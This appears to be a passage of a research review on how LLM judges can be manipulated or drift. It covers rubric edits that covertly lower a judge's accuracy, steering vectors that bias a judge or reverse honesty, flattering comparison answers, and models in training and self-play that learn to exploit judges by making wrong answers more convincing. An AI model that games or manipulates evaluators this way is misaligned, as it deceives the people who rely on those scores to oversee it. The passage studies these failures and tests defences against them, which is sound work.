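Ding and colleagues tested whether somebody could cause this drift on purpose. The editor could change only the rubric, not the judge's weights or the answers, but had labelled samples from both the benchmark and the target domain. The researchers made four benchmark-target pairs from five datasets of human preferences. Two pairs tested helpfulness, with UltraFeedback as the benchmark and either real-world questions or creative writing from Chatbot Arena as the target. The other two tested harmlessness. One used PKU-SafeRLHF as the benchmark and RMB as the target, and the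 other used Anthropic's hh-rlhf as the benchmark and PKU-SafeRLHF as the target. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rubrics, and the main judge was Qwen3-14B. The final tests used 1,000 unseen comparisons from each domain.

The table gives accuracy in per cent and changes in percentage points. The last two columns show how target accuracy changed under two other ways of rewriting the rubric.

| Target domain | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy | Change on target | Change when optimising for the benchmark only | Change with random rewriting |
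|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 72.8 → 73.2 | 61.9 → 52.4 | −9.5 | −1.5 | −4.7 |
| Creative writing | 72.8 → 72.1 | 59.1 → 54.5 | −4.6 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| RMB | 68.6 → 70.6 | 82.6 → 54.7 | −27.9 | +2.4 | −2.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4 → 69.1 | 69.8 → 62.7 | −7.1 | −4.7 | −2.1 |

The paper's summary reports falls of up to "9.5%" for helpfulness and "27.9%" for harmlessness. These are percentage points, and the relative falls are about 15% and 34%.

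The fall of 27.9 points is much larger than typical. The researchers tried three more pairs, and the median fall across all seven was 4.6 points. When they swapped the roles of PKU-SafeRLHF and RMB, making RMB the benchmark, the fall was only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance in a test of this size.

Some of the drift might be ordinary overfitting, in which a rubric fits the benchmark so closely that it works less well elsewhere. But optimising for the benchmark alone did less damage than the deliberate edits in every pair, and it improved accuracy on RMB. The difference was less clear on PKU-SafeRLHF, where optimising for the benchmark alone lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, about two thirds of the fall that the deliberate edits caused.

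Random rewriting also did less damage, but it was not fully random. The researchers generated the versions without feedback, then picked the one that did worst on a sample from the target domain while still passing the benchmark. An editor who can see results from the target domain may therefore shift a judge by a few points just by choosing among rewrites that were not designed to manipulate it.

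The edited rubrics also worked on judges they had not been tuned for. With Gemma-3-27B-it and DeepSeek-V3 as judges, target accuracy fell by 2.1 to 21.7 points, while benchmark accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points. Replacing the judge would therefore not reliably undo the drift.

Accuracy alone does not show that the judge acquired a new preference. It chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and three of the results in the table are close to that. A confused judge would score about the same. The researchers' examples are better evidence of a consistent shift. When a question asked whether the AI cheats at games, the judge using the original rubric agreed with people in preferring a denial that explained why cheating is unfair, but with the edited rubric it preferred a bare "no". In the helpfulness examples, too, the edited rubrics gave more weight to brevity.

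A judge that consistently prefers short answers would favour models that write them. Ding and colleagues measured lost accuracy, but did not test whether an edit could raise a chosen model's rank on a leaderboard.

Reading the new rubric would probably not have exposed the problem. In blind comparisons, two language models consistently preferred the edited rubrics to the originals, and human readers also favoured them, though each evaluator made only 30 judgments per setting. Rewarding brevity is often sensible, and a reader cannot easily tell from the text how much weight a judge will give it.

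### Why small changes can matter

Judges also respond to parts of a rubric that carry no meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels, so that a low number stood for a good answer, but kept each level's description. The researchers converted the scores back to the original scale and compared them with the judge's earlier scores, allowing for its normal variation between runs. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, no judge was fully immune to the change.

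Judges can also miss changes that reverse a rubric's meaning. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, so that a judge following the rubric should have reversed its verdict every time. The judge they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the failures may come from bad test cases. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, and these did better than chance. Even the verdicts of a judge that followed the rubric could be partly predictable this way, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

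Specifying in advance how the judge should interpret each criterion may help. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a system that does this and ties each judgment to evidence in the text. The system's scores agreed better with human scores in most settings, and stayed more stable when the researchers reworded or reordered criteria without changing their meaning. This should protect against unintended effects of wording, but if somebody has changed the rubric's priorities, the judge will apply the new ones just as consistently.

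Rubrics can also leave gaps that submitters can exploit without editing the rubric. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences or adding irrelevant ones. They measured how quickly scores fell on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. Reversing the meaning lowered scores sharply. Adding irrelevant text had much less effect, and the researchers often had to alter more than 35% of sentences before the score fell by a quarter. This is probably because a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain may not list what it should leave out. *RubricRobustness* shows that padding often goes unpunished, but it doesn't show that padding raises scores.

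### From the judge's verdicts into trained models

Ding and colleagues tested whether the drift carried over into models trained on the judge's verdicts. They had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs of answers per domain, once with the original rubric and once with the edited one. They then trained models on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other.

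DeepSeek-V3 compared the resulting models' answers. If the edited rubric had made no difference, the models trained on its labels would have won about 50% of the time. In the target domains, they won 40.2% of the time for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. They also won less than half the time in the benchmark domains, 43.1% for helpfulness and 33.7% for harmlessness, although the judge's accuracy there had not fallen. The lowest win rate was 23.9%, on a benchmark domain after training on labels from both harmlessness domains.

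Two judges can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, which can explain the losses on the benchmark domains. Scattered errors partly cancel out in training, but if the same number of errors all favour short answers, the model learns to write short answers. The researchers similarly explain that validation checks a fixed set of comparisons, while training depends on the whole pattern of the judge's preferences.

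DeepSeek-V3 had also rewritten the rubrics, so it was not a fully independent evaluator. But the researchers also used two separate reward models (models trained to score answers), which gave higher scores to the models trained with the original rubric. A model rated worse on harmlessness was not always more dangerous. In the researchers' example, the model trained on the edited rubric's labels refused too many harmless requests.

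### Defences that reduced the drift

Ding and colleagues tested three common safeguards. The first gave the judge two or four example judgments that followed the original rubric. The second took a majority vote of three judges, all using the edited rubric. The third accepted a new rubric only if it also performed well on a second benchmark. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the edited rubric still lowered target accuracy with each safeguard.

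| Target domain | No defence | Example judgments | Three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Example judgments barely helped, and slightly increased the loss on creative writing. They did more harm to another judge, Gemma-3-27B-it, whose accuracy on real-world questions fell from 58.3% to 51.2% with two examples. Having three judges vote helped noticeably only on real-world questions, since judges with the same slanted rubric tend to make the same mistakes.

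Testing on a second benchmark was the best defence for three of the four targets. It didn't help with RMB because the edited rubric also improved the judge's accuracy on the second benchmark, from 86.9% to 89.2%. The other results may overstate how well this defence works, because the researchers tested rubrics they had already produced, and an editor who knew about the second benchmark could prepare for it.

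A more direct remedy is to collect human labels from the target domain. The damaging edits in this study relied on such labels, and an evaluator who had them could measure the drift. About a hundred labelled comparisons should be enough to detect a fall of 28 points, but detecting a fall of 5 points would take at least several hundred. Collecting labels is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which domains will matter.

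### Drift without an attacker

Ding and colleagues' set-up led the model that rewrote the rubrics to treat its edits as improvements, not as attempts to do harm. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a version of the study for a 2026 conference, presents the same drift as a failure of natural-looking refinement, and its summary does not mention attacks.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that honest refinement can do similar damage. In the paper's main test, an AI agent inspects an artificial cloud-computing system and reports its security problems. A judge then checks the report against a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the report passes only if every answer is yes. The researchers asked Claude models to review a handwritten checklist for gaps and ambiguities. After four rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, the share of correct reports that passed had fallen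 from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. The model had added requirements that were never part of the task, such as giving advice on how to fix the problems.

Small errors add up quickly under this kind of scoring. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct reports pass all ten (0.95^10). Accuracy can hide this problem when most reports in the test set are flawed. One model-written checklist passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones, so it would be 89% accurate if nine in ten reports were flawed.

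Self-review could also make a rubric too lenient. When the researchers started from a checklist a model had improved using human labels, Opus deleted a general check for missing problems on the grounds that it was vague. Before self-review, the judge caught every omission the checklist's author had not anticipated. After four rounds, it caught 25% of them in one run and 8% in the other.

An ordinary acceptance test stopped most of the bad revisions, rejecting every round in nine of ten sequences. In the tenth, a revision by Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed no verdicts on the reports used for the test, but it cut the share of correct reports that passed outside that set from 95.8% to 70.8%. This meets both of Ding and colleagues' conditions, although the drop was only six of 24 reports.

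The strongest safeguard Asgari and colleagues tried protected checks that people had written or human labels had inspired. It also tested each other change separately, for what it caught and what it wrongly failed. With this safeguard, nine of the ten sequences stayed within 5 points of their starting quality. The researchers did not test it against an editor trying to get around it, and all their judges and revisers were Claude models.

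Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports an accident in an early prototype for grading code. An automatic optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the evaluation software recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. The reference scores happened to be closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system accepted the placeholder as an improvement.

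A harmful edit is therefore weak evidence of intent, even if it passed the benchmark and benefited somebody. Asgari and colleagues warn that a model family's preferences could enter a rubric used to grade it without anyone planning this, though they did not measure whether its scores would rise. An investigator would learn more from records of which versions the editor rejected, and whether the editor had seen results from the target domain, than from the final text. If an editor had seen those results and still repeatedly chose versions that did worse in that domain, an innocent explanation would be hard to find.

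## Comparison answers made by steering a model's internal activations

Even with a good rubric, a judge that sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with, which matters most when faults are subtle. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) studied judges that look for manipulation, such as false expertise or invented urgency, which an answer can contain without stating anything untrue. Their method, JUSSA (Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives), makes the assessed model write a more honest answer to the same question, then shows the judge both. This comparison answer isn't assumed to be correct.

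### Steering vectors

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Some traits of a model's output, such as honesty or cheerfulness, correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations, so shifting the activations in one of these directions can strengthen that trait.

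A steering vector is a list of the same length that somebody adds to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, v for the steering vector and α for the strength. A negative α subtracts the vector. The model's weights stay the same, and the effect ends when the addition stops.

There are two common ways to find v. In contrastive activation addition, researchers run the model on examples with and without some behaviour, average the activations of each group, and take the difference. The other method starts with any vector and adjusts it step by step until the model produces a chosen text. JUSSA uses the second method and needs only one example.

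### How JUSSA works

1. The evaluator writes two prompts for the same question. The base prompt asks it plainly, while the provoking prompt adds an instruction that invites manipulation. The assessed model answers both.
2. The evaluator trains a vector that makes the model give its honest base answer even when it receives the provoking prompt.
3. For each answer to be judged, the model answers the same prompt again with the vector added. This produces the honest alternative.
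4. The judge receives the plain question, the original answer and the alternative. It scores both answers from 0 to 10 for correctness and for dishonesty, but only the original answer's scores count.

The training in step 2 minimises this quantity:

L(v) = − Σ log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x, v), summed over k = 1 to m

x is the provoking prompt, and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the honest base answer. P is the probability that the model, with v added, gives to the next token of that answer after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. If v raises the probability of a token from 0.1 to 0.5, that token's contribution to the total falls from 2.30 to 0.69. Training changes only v. "Honest" here means close to what the model writes when nobody provokes it, and Eshuijs and colleagues say that they use the word as a convenient label for non-manipulative behaviour.

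The assessed model in the main experiments was Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Training took about 30 steps on a 50-token answer, and each judged answer then needed one extra generation.

In one example, the question was whether a "growth mindset" is the key to professional success. The provoked answer cited a survey in which 92% of experts supposedly agreed it was crucial. The steered alternative explained that no single factor guarantees success. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest judge, gave the provoked answer 2 out of 10 for manipulation when it saw the answer alone, and 7 when it also saw the alternative. Its score for the honest base answer rose only from 1 to 2.

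### Results with strong and weak judges

The researchers measured the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a random manipulative answer a higher dishonesty score than a random honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. Suppose a judge gives two manipulative answers scores of 7 and 4, and two honest ones scores of 4 and 2. It orders three of the four manipulative-honest pairs correctly and ties on the other, so its AUROC is 3.5 / 4, or 0.875.

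The manipulation dataset had 520 questions, 40 in each of 13 categories. The researchers kept nine categories after checking the data. Across those nine, JUSSA raised the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.946 with GPT-4.1 as judge, and from 0.859 to 0.929 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. With JUSSA, GPT-4.1 therefore ranked about half as many pairs in the wrong order.

The smallest judge got worse. When the researchers pooled all nine categories, which makes the task harder, GPT-4.1 improved from 0.846 to 0.911, but GPT-4.1 nano fell from 0.813 to 0.730. To find out why, they split the pairs of answers by whether each judge had ranked them correctly without the alternative:

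| Judge | Pairs first ranked wrongly | AUROC on these pairs | Pairs first ranked correctly | AUROC on these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 128 | 0.492 → 0.630 | 232 | 0.980 → 0.785 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 111 | 0.450 → 0.773 | 249 | 0.947 → 0.959 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 0.485 → 0.815 | 295 | 0.930 → 0.945 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80 | 0.440 → 0.808 | 280 | 0.949 → 0.962 |

Nearly all the gains came from pairs the judge had first got wrong. Some of this is regression to the mean, as the researchers acknowledge, because a judge that made a mistake partly by bad luck will tend to do better on any second try. This less easily explains the smallest judge's losses on easy pairs, where the second answer seems to have interfered with its judgments.

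The second dataset tested sycophancy, or flattering the user. Gemma commented on 300 poems, either after a request to be objective or after the user had said "I really like this poem." Here the pattern reversed, with GPT-4.1 nano improving from 0.709 to 0.848 and GPT-4.1 falling from 0.957 to 0.907. The flattery was fairly obvious, so the strong judge had little room to improve. A judge's size therefore doesn't reliably predict whether JUSSA will help it, and an evaluator would have to test each combination of judge and task.

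### Human checks on the data

In these experiments, the researchers labelled an answer manipulative if the model wrote it after a prompt meant to provoke manipulation. This label could be wrong, since the model might ignore the provocation or manipulate without it. The researchers first had GPT-4.1 compare the two answers to each question side by side. In four of the 13 categories, it often failed to find the expected difference, so they left those categories out of the tests. GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges under test, so leaving them out probably inflated its scores both with and without JUSSA.

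People then ranked answers to 130 of the questions, with three annotators for each. In the nine remaining categories, they ranked the provoked answer as more manipulative than the base answer 92% of the time and more manipulative than the steered answer 89% of the time. Steering also restored correctness. On a scale from 0 to 5, base answers averaged 3.6, provoked answers 2.6 and steered answers 3.7.

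But the annotators often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha for their rankings was only 0.23, partly because most ratings favored the same side, so much of the agreement could have occurred by chance. Subtle manipulation is also a matter of degree. The human results support the claim that provoked answers were more manipulative overall, but they can't establish which answer in a particular pair was worse.

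### How much of the gain comes from steering

Eshuijs and colleagues also generated alternative answers without a steering vector, either by prompting Gemma to be objective and honest or by having it answer again. The table gives the pooled AUROC with GPT-4.1 as judge.

| What the judge saw | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One answer | 0.846 |
| The answer and a resampled one | 0.778 |
| The answer and one written after a request for honesty | 0.876 |
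| The answer and a steered one | 0.911 |

Asking the model to be honest gave nearly half the benefit of steering and required no access to the model's internals. The advantage of steering also depends on the training example. The researchers trained nine vectors, each on an example from a different category, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.846 to 0.911. The average, 0.884, was only slightly better than the result of asking for honesty. The main experiments used the best of the nine.

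The vector may have changed style as well as honesty. Statements that an AI had written the answer were much more common in steered answers, which could help a judge notice that the original answer was less cautious. The researchers accept that they can't fully separate the effects of style and honesty. The method also worked on another assessed model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.892.

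They argue that steering is safer in evaluation than in a deployed product, because the steered text never reaches a user and a failed attempt leaves the original assessment intact. The resampling result is evidence against the second reason, because an unhelpful alternative made the judge less accurate than no alternative. Evaluators may be able to screen out some failures with a classifier like the one in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), which predicts early in a generation whether steering will work. On concepts it had not seen before, the classifier scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect.

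### Reversing the honesty vector

Eshuijs and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that somebody could negate an honesty vector to promote dishonesty, though they did not test this. They add that steering methods in general share this risk.

Results from other studies are mixed. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with a deception vector, and an automated judge scored its answers for fabrication from 0 to 100. Adding the vector raised the average score from 0 to 78 under instructions to be honest, and subtracting it lowered the score from 93 to 7 under instructions to deceive. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also reports control in both directions, with positive steering raising the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%.

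*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) found the opposite in small models. A direction reliably detected lies, but adding it to honest runs produced incoherent text instead of lies in all eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs never restored the truth.

It is especially uncertain whether JUSSA's own vector would work in reverse, because training optimizes only the effect of adding it. Subtracting it might produce manipulation or just bad text. When a vector is instead the difference between two groups' averages, both directions have a clear meaning, because swapping the groups gives exactly its negative.

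Even if the reversal worked, it would add little to what a person with this access can already do. The researchers made Gemma manipulative with ordinary instructions, which are easier to produce than a vector. A reversed vector would be more useful for changing a model's behaviour without leaving a suspicious instruction in its prompt.

### Choosing a comparison answer that flatters

If a judge scores an answer by contrast with a comparison answer, whoever controls the comparison could also raise the answer's score by supplying a poor one. For example, a slightly manipulative answer might look honest beside a blatantly manipulative one. This is an inference that Eshuijs and colleagues did not test.

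The closest evidence is the resampling result, in which an arbitrary alternative lowered AUROC from 0.846 to 0.778. This shows that the choice of alternative affects the judge's accuracy, but not that a poor alternative makes the answer beside it look more honest. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if poor alternatives lowered every dishonesty score by two points, all the answers would look more honest but AUROC would not change. To test for this effect, researchers would have to hold an answer fixed, vary the quality of its alternative and record the answer's score.

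Studies of other kinds of choices suggest that adding an option could either help or hurt a similar one. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested for the "attraction effect", in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often showed this effect when choosing between job candidates, though not for every occupation. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a result closer to vote splitting. When a model called Jev sorted banking queries into categories, adding an option similar to a wrong answer drew probability away from that answer. An extra option changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, or 15% if it paraphrased an existing option. A manipulator would therefore need to experiment on the judge they are targeting to learn which kind of comparison helps.

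Some leaderboards, including AlpacaEval, take every comparison answer from one fixed model, known as the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the correlation (Kendall's tau) between the resulting ranking and a human one ranged from 0.581 with Qwen3 32B as anchor to 0.324 with o3. o3 was the strongest model in the set and beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts revealed little about how the others compared. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

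Unlike a JUSSA alternative, a shared anchor can't be tailored to one competitor's answer. But since the ranking depends on the anchor, an organiser could try several and publish the ranking that puts a favoured model highest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied accuracy and did not test this kind of manipulation. An evaluator could guard against it by naming the anchor before seeing any results.

### Steering the judge itself

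JUSSA steers the assessed model, but other researchers have steered the judge itself. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to try to stop it from favouring its own text. Llama chose between its own summaries of news articles and GPT-3.5's, and the majority vote of three other models determined which was better. The best steering vectors flipped 97% of the choices in which Llama had preferred its own summary against the majority. Retraining flipped 49%, and a warning in the prompt about the bias flipped none.

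However, the vectors also overturned many votes in which the majority agreed that Llama's summary was better. They seem to have pushed the judge away from its own text regardless of quality. The bias labels are also doubtful, because people who checked the votes labelled as biased agreed with the three-model majority only 43.8% of the time. Since there were only two summaries to choose from, people sided with Llama more often than not, so some of the "corrections" probably made its verdicts worse.

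Barzdukas and colleagues give no figures for steering towards self-preference. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports that adding or subtracting a related vector changes whether the model claims to have written a text. This makes steering towards self-preference plausible, but claiming to have written a text is different from preferring it.

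In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) did measure both directions. They had Llama-3.1-8B score answers from 1 to 10, and added cues that should not affect the score, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. From cases where a cue had clearly lowered the score, they calculated a vector for how the cue changed the model's activations. They then added this vector while the model judged answers without the cue, and subtracted it while the model judged answers with the cue. The table shows how many points the scores moved.

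| Cue | Shift from the cue's text | Shift from adding the vector | Shift from adding a random vector | Share of bias removed by subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks showing missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Note that reviewers disliked the answer | 1.66 | 3.43 | 0.31 | 61% |
| Unfavourable note about revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.18 | 52% |

The same vector can therefore create a bias or remove more than half of it. The random vectors had the same length but moved scores far less, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers also let the text-based attack search for its most effective wording, the steering vectors still moved scores 45% to 60% further than the attack did.

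All three vectors in the table lowered scores. The only vector tested that raised them was based on a claim that the answer had been carefully revised, and it raised them by 0.85 points. This suggests that it is easier to lower a rival's scores than to raise a favourite's. Strong steering also changed the ranking of the answers. After the shift of 3.43 points, the rank correlation with the original scores was only 0.58, so an evaluator who compared the two sets of scores would notice.

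*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a single direction has so much influence. The researchers traced which components five open models use when they judge. Different judging tasks shared many components in the middle and later layers, and separate components then turned the judgment into a number or a yes-or-no verdict. In one example, steering Gemma-3-12B along one direction in a shared component moved a rating from 3 to 4. A manipulator who found such a direction might be able to shift several kinds of verdict at once, though the researchers did not test this.

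Steering can also change a verdict for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) rearranged the answer options in multiple-choice tests while keeping the steering fixed. Depending on the model and dataset, the steering's effect followed either an answer's meaning or its label or position. A vector that appears to make a pairwise judge fairer should therefore be tested with the options relabelled.

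### The access each use requires

| Use | Access needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Making honest alternatives with JUSSA | Activations of the assessed model | Its developer, or anyone if the weights are open |
| Reversing the honesty vector | The same | The same |
| Supplying a poor comparison answer | Control of what the judge reads | The evaluator, or a developer who supplies the alternatives |
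| Steering the judge | Activations of the judge | Whoever runs an open judge, or the supplier of a closed one |

An outside evaluator can't use JUSSA on a closed model without the developer's help. If the developer produces the comparison answers, it controls both sides of the comparison and has an interest in the result. Asking the model to be honest avoids this problem because the evaluator can do it through the model's ordinary interface, but this method is somewhat less accurate.

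Somebody who only submits answers can't steer a judge, but an evaluator with an open judge can do it with little equipment. Luikham steered a model with 70 billion parameters through NDIF, a service that lets researchers work with the internals of open models on NDIF's machines. Practising on one judge would be imperfect preparation for steering another, because a vector carries over only partly between models. Xu and colleagues compared bias directions in three judges and found cosine similarities of 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same direction and unrelated directions average about 0.

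A steered judge would be hard to detect from its files, because the steering vector acts only while the model runs and can leave the rubric, the answers and the stored weights exactly as published. An auditor can check an open judge by rerunning a sample of the answers on a clean copy and comparing the scores. Only the supplier can do this with a closed judge, so users have to trust that the supplier is running the model it describes.

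## Optimising answers against a judge, and making the judge answer first

Someone who can't control the rubric, the comparison answers or the judge can still raise a system's score by adjusting the system until the judge rates its answers highly. Developers do this all the time, usually without bad intent, when they keep the prompts and models that score best or train a model on the judge's verdicts. They are then optimising for the same scores they use to measure quality.

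The simplest way to optimise answers against a judge is best-of-N selection, in which a system writes N answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Each extra answer is another chance for the judge's errors to decide the result. Training goes further, because the model learns to write more answers like the ones the judge approved.

A judge that reasons before scoring doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and then trained models on the small judges' scores. When the small judges scored without reasoning, their scores for the models kept rising, but gpt-oss-120b's scores eventually fell, which exposed the reward hacking. When the small judges reasoned first, the models also scored very well with gpt-oss-120b, but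 their answers showed that they had learned to exploit the judges instead of doing what users asked. One of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, beat the baseline Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. It ranked above much stronger models such as o4-mini, even though the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, wasn't used in training.

A second judge is therefore a poor substitute for a held-out check. Mathematics problems, unlike creative writing, have answer keys, so researchers can use them to measure how far a judge's approval differs from actual correctness.

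### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied self-play, in which a model improves by judging its own work. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions that each have one number as the answer. The main experiments used the small open model Qwen3-4B and worked as follows:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions.
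2. The same model judges each answer without a reference answer.
3. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to favour answers it accepted over answers it rejected.
4. The cycle repeats.

To measure the training's actual effect, Zhou checked the model's final answers on 1,319 separate test questions against the correct numbers. The paper calls this held-out check a "hidden anchor" because the correct numbers never appear in a prompt or affect the training.

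The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20. The results were similar in all three runs. When Zhou ran a control experiment that rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's scores stayed in line with accuracy, which rose slightly. This is good evidence that the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval and not from the training method.

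However, the judge already passed 72% of answers before self-play began, when only 21% were correct. This gap accounts for about two thirds of the final difference.

The accuracy was also artificially low, because the model had to return only a final answer and a short trace of its working, in a fixed format and with its reasoning mode off. Given room to reason, the same model solves about 93% of these problems. Zhou restricted the format deliberately to imitate a model working at the limit of its ability. When the models could reason step by step, they started at an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.88, and after self-play the pass rate exceeded accuracy by only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model started at 0.89, the judge was slightly too strict.

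After self-play, the model's wrong answers were more convincing but no more frequent. Zhou kept the original judge fixed and had it assess wrong answers from before and after self-play on a subset of 128 questions. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The wrong answers it accepted were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes. They were shorter than before, so the model was not simply exploiting a bias towards length.

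Self-play does not always have this effect. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs but did not rise in the other two. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five runs.

Selection alone can also inflate scores. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and choose among them as its own judge. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate. With the best of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the true pass rate had risen only from 27% to 29%.

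### The judge-truth gap

The judge-truth gap is the judge's pass rate minus the true share of correct answers. It depends on the accuracy a, the false-positive rate f, and the false-negative rate n (the share of correct answers that the judge rejects).

A share a of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts 1 − n of those. The remaining 1 − a are wrong, and the judge accepts f of them. This gives

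pass rate = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a)f − a·n

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. After self-play, one of Zhou's runs had an accuracy of about 0.20, a false-positive rate of 0.91 and a false-negative rate of 0.04. The gap was therefore

0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.728 − 0.008 = 0.72

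The average over all three runs was slightly higher, at 0.735.

If the same judge assessed a model with an accuracy of 0.85, the gap would be only 0.15 × 0.91 − 0.85 × 0.04, or about 0.10. The judge would be just as bad at spotting wrong answers, but there would be fewer of them.

Since the false-positive rate can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. Zhou calls this bound "falsifiable", but it follows from the fact that no pass rate can exceed 100%. It could fail only if somebody used the accuracy from before training and training then made the model worse. How close the gap comes to the bound is more informative:

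| Setting | Accuracy before self-play | Upper bound on the gap | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, restricted format | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, restricted format | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

In the restricted format, the gap exceeded 90% of its maximum. Even with step-by-step reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers after self-play. High accuracy therefore protects the overall score but does not make the judge reliable.

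A bad judge can also have a small gap, because its two kinds of error can cancel out. If half the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the gap is zero but one verdict in five is wrong. An evaluator should therefore report both error rates as well as the gap.

Zhou also proposes a warning score that an evaluator can calculate before any training. The score is the judge's false-positive rate multiplied by 1 − a, which is the first term of the gap. It ranked most of Zhou's settings by how much inflation followed, and it explains why Llama-3.1-8B, a stricter judge of its own answers, was harder to exploit. But the score makes up most of the starting gap, so its association with a large final gap is unsurprising.

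### Judges that share their mistakes

One defence is to use judges that had no part in the training. Zhou had several other models assess Qwen3-4B's wrong answers, and formed a panel that accepted an answer only if all three of its members did. The table gives the false-positive rates from one run.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
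| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of these three, unanimous | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B, not on the panel | 57% | 77% |

The panel still accepted 55% of wrong answers, only slightly fewer than Llama did alone. This was the most favourable of the three runs, which averaged 65%.

Shared mistakes are only part of the explanation. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel's false-positive rate would have been the product of the three individual rates. That product was 24% before self-play, so shared mistakes nearly doubled the panel's rate. It rose to 47% after self-play, which had made the answers more convincing to all three judges. Each judge now accepted most wrong answers on its own, and no voting rule can do much to correct that.

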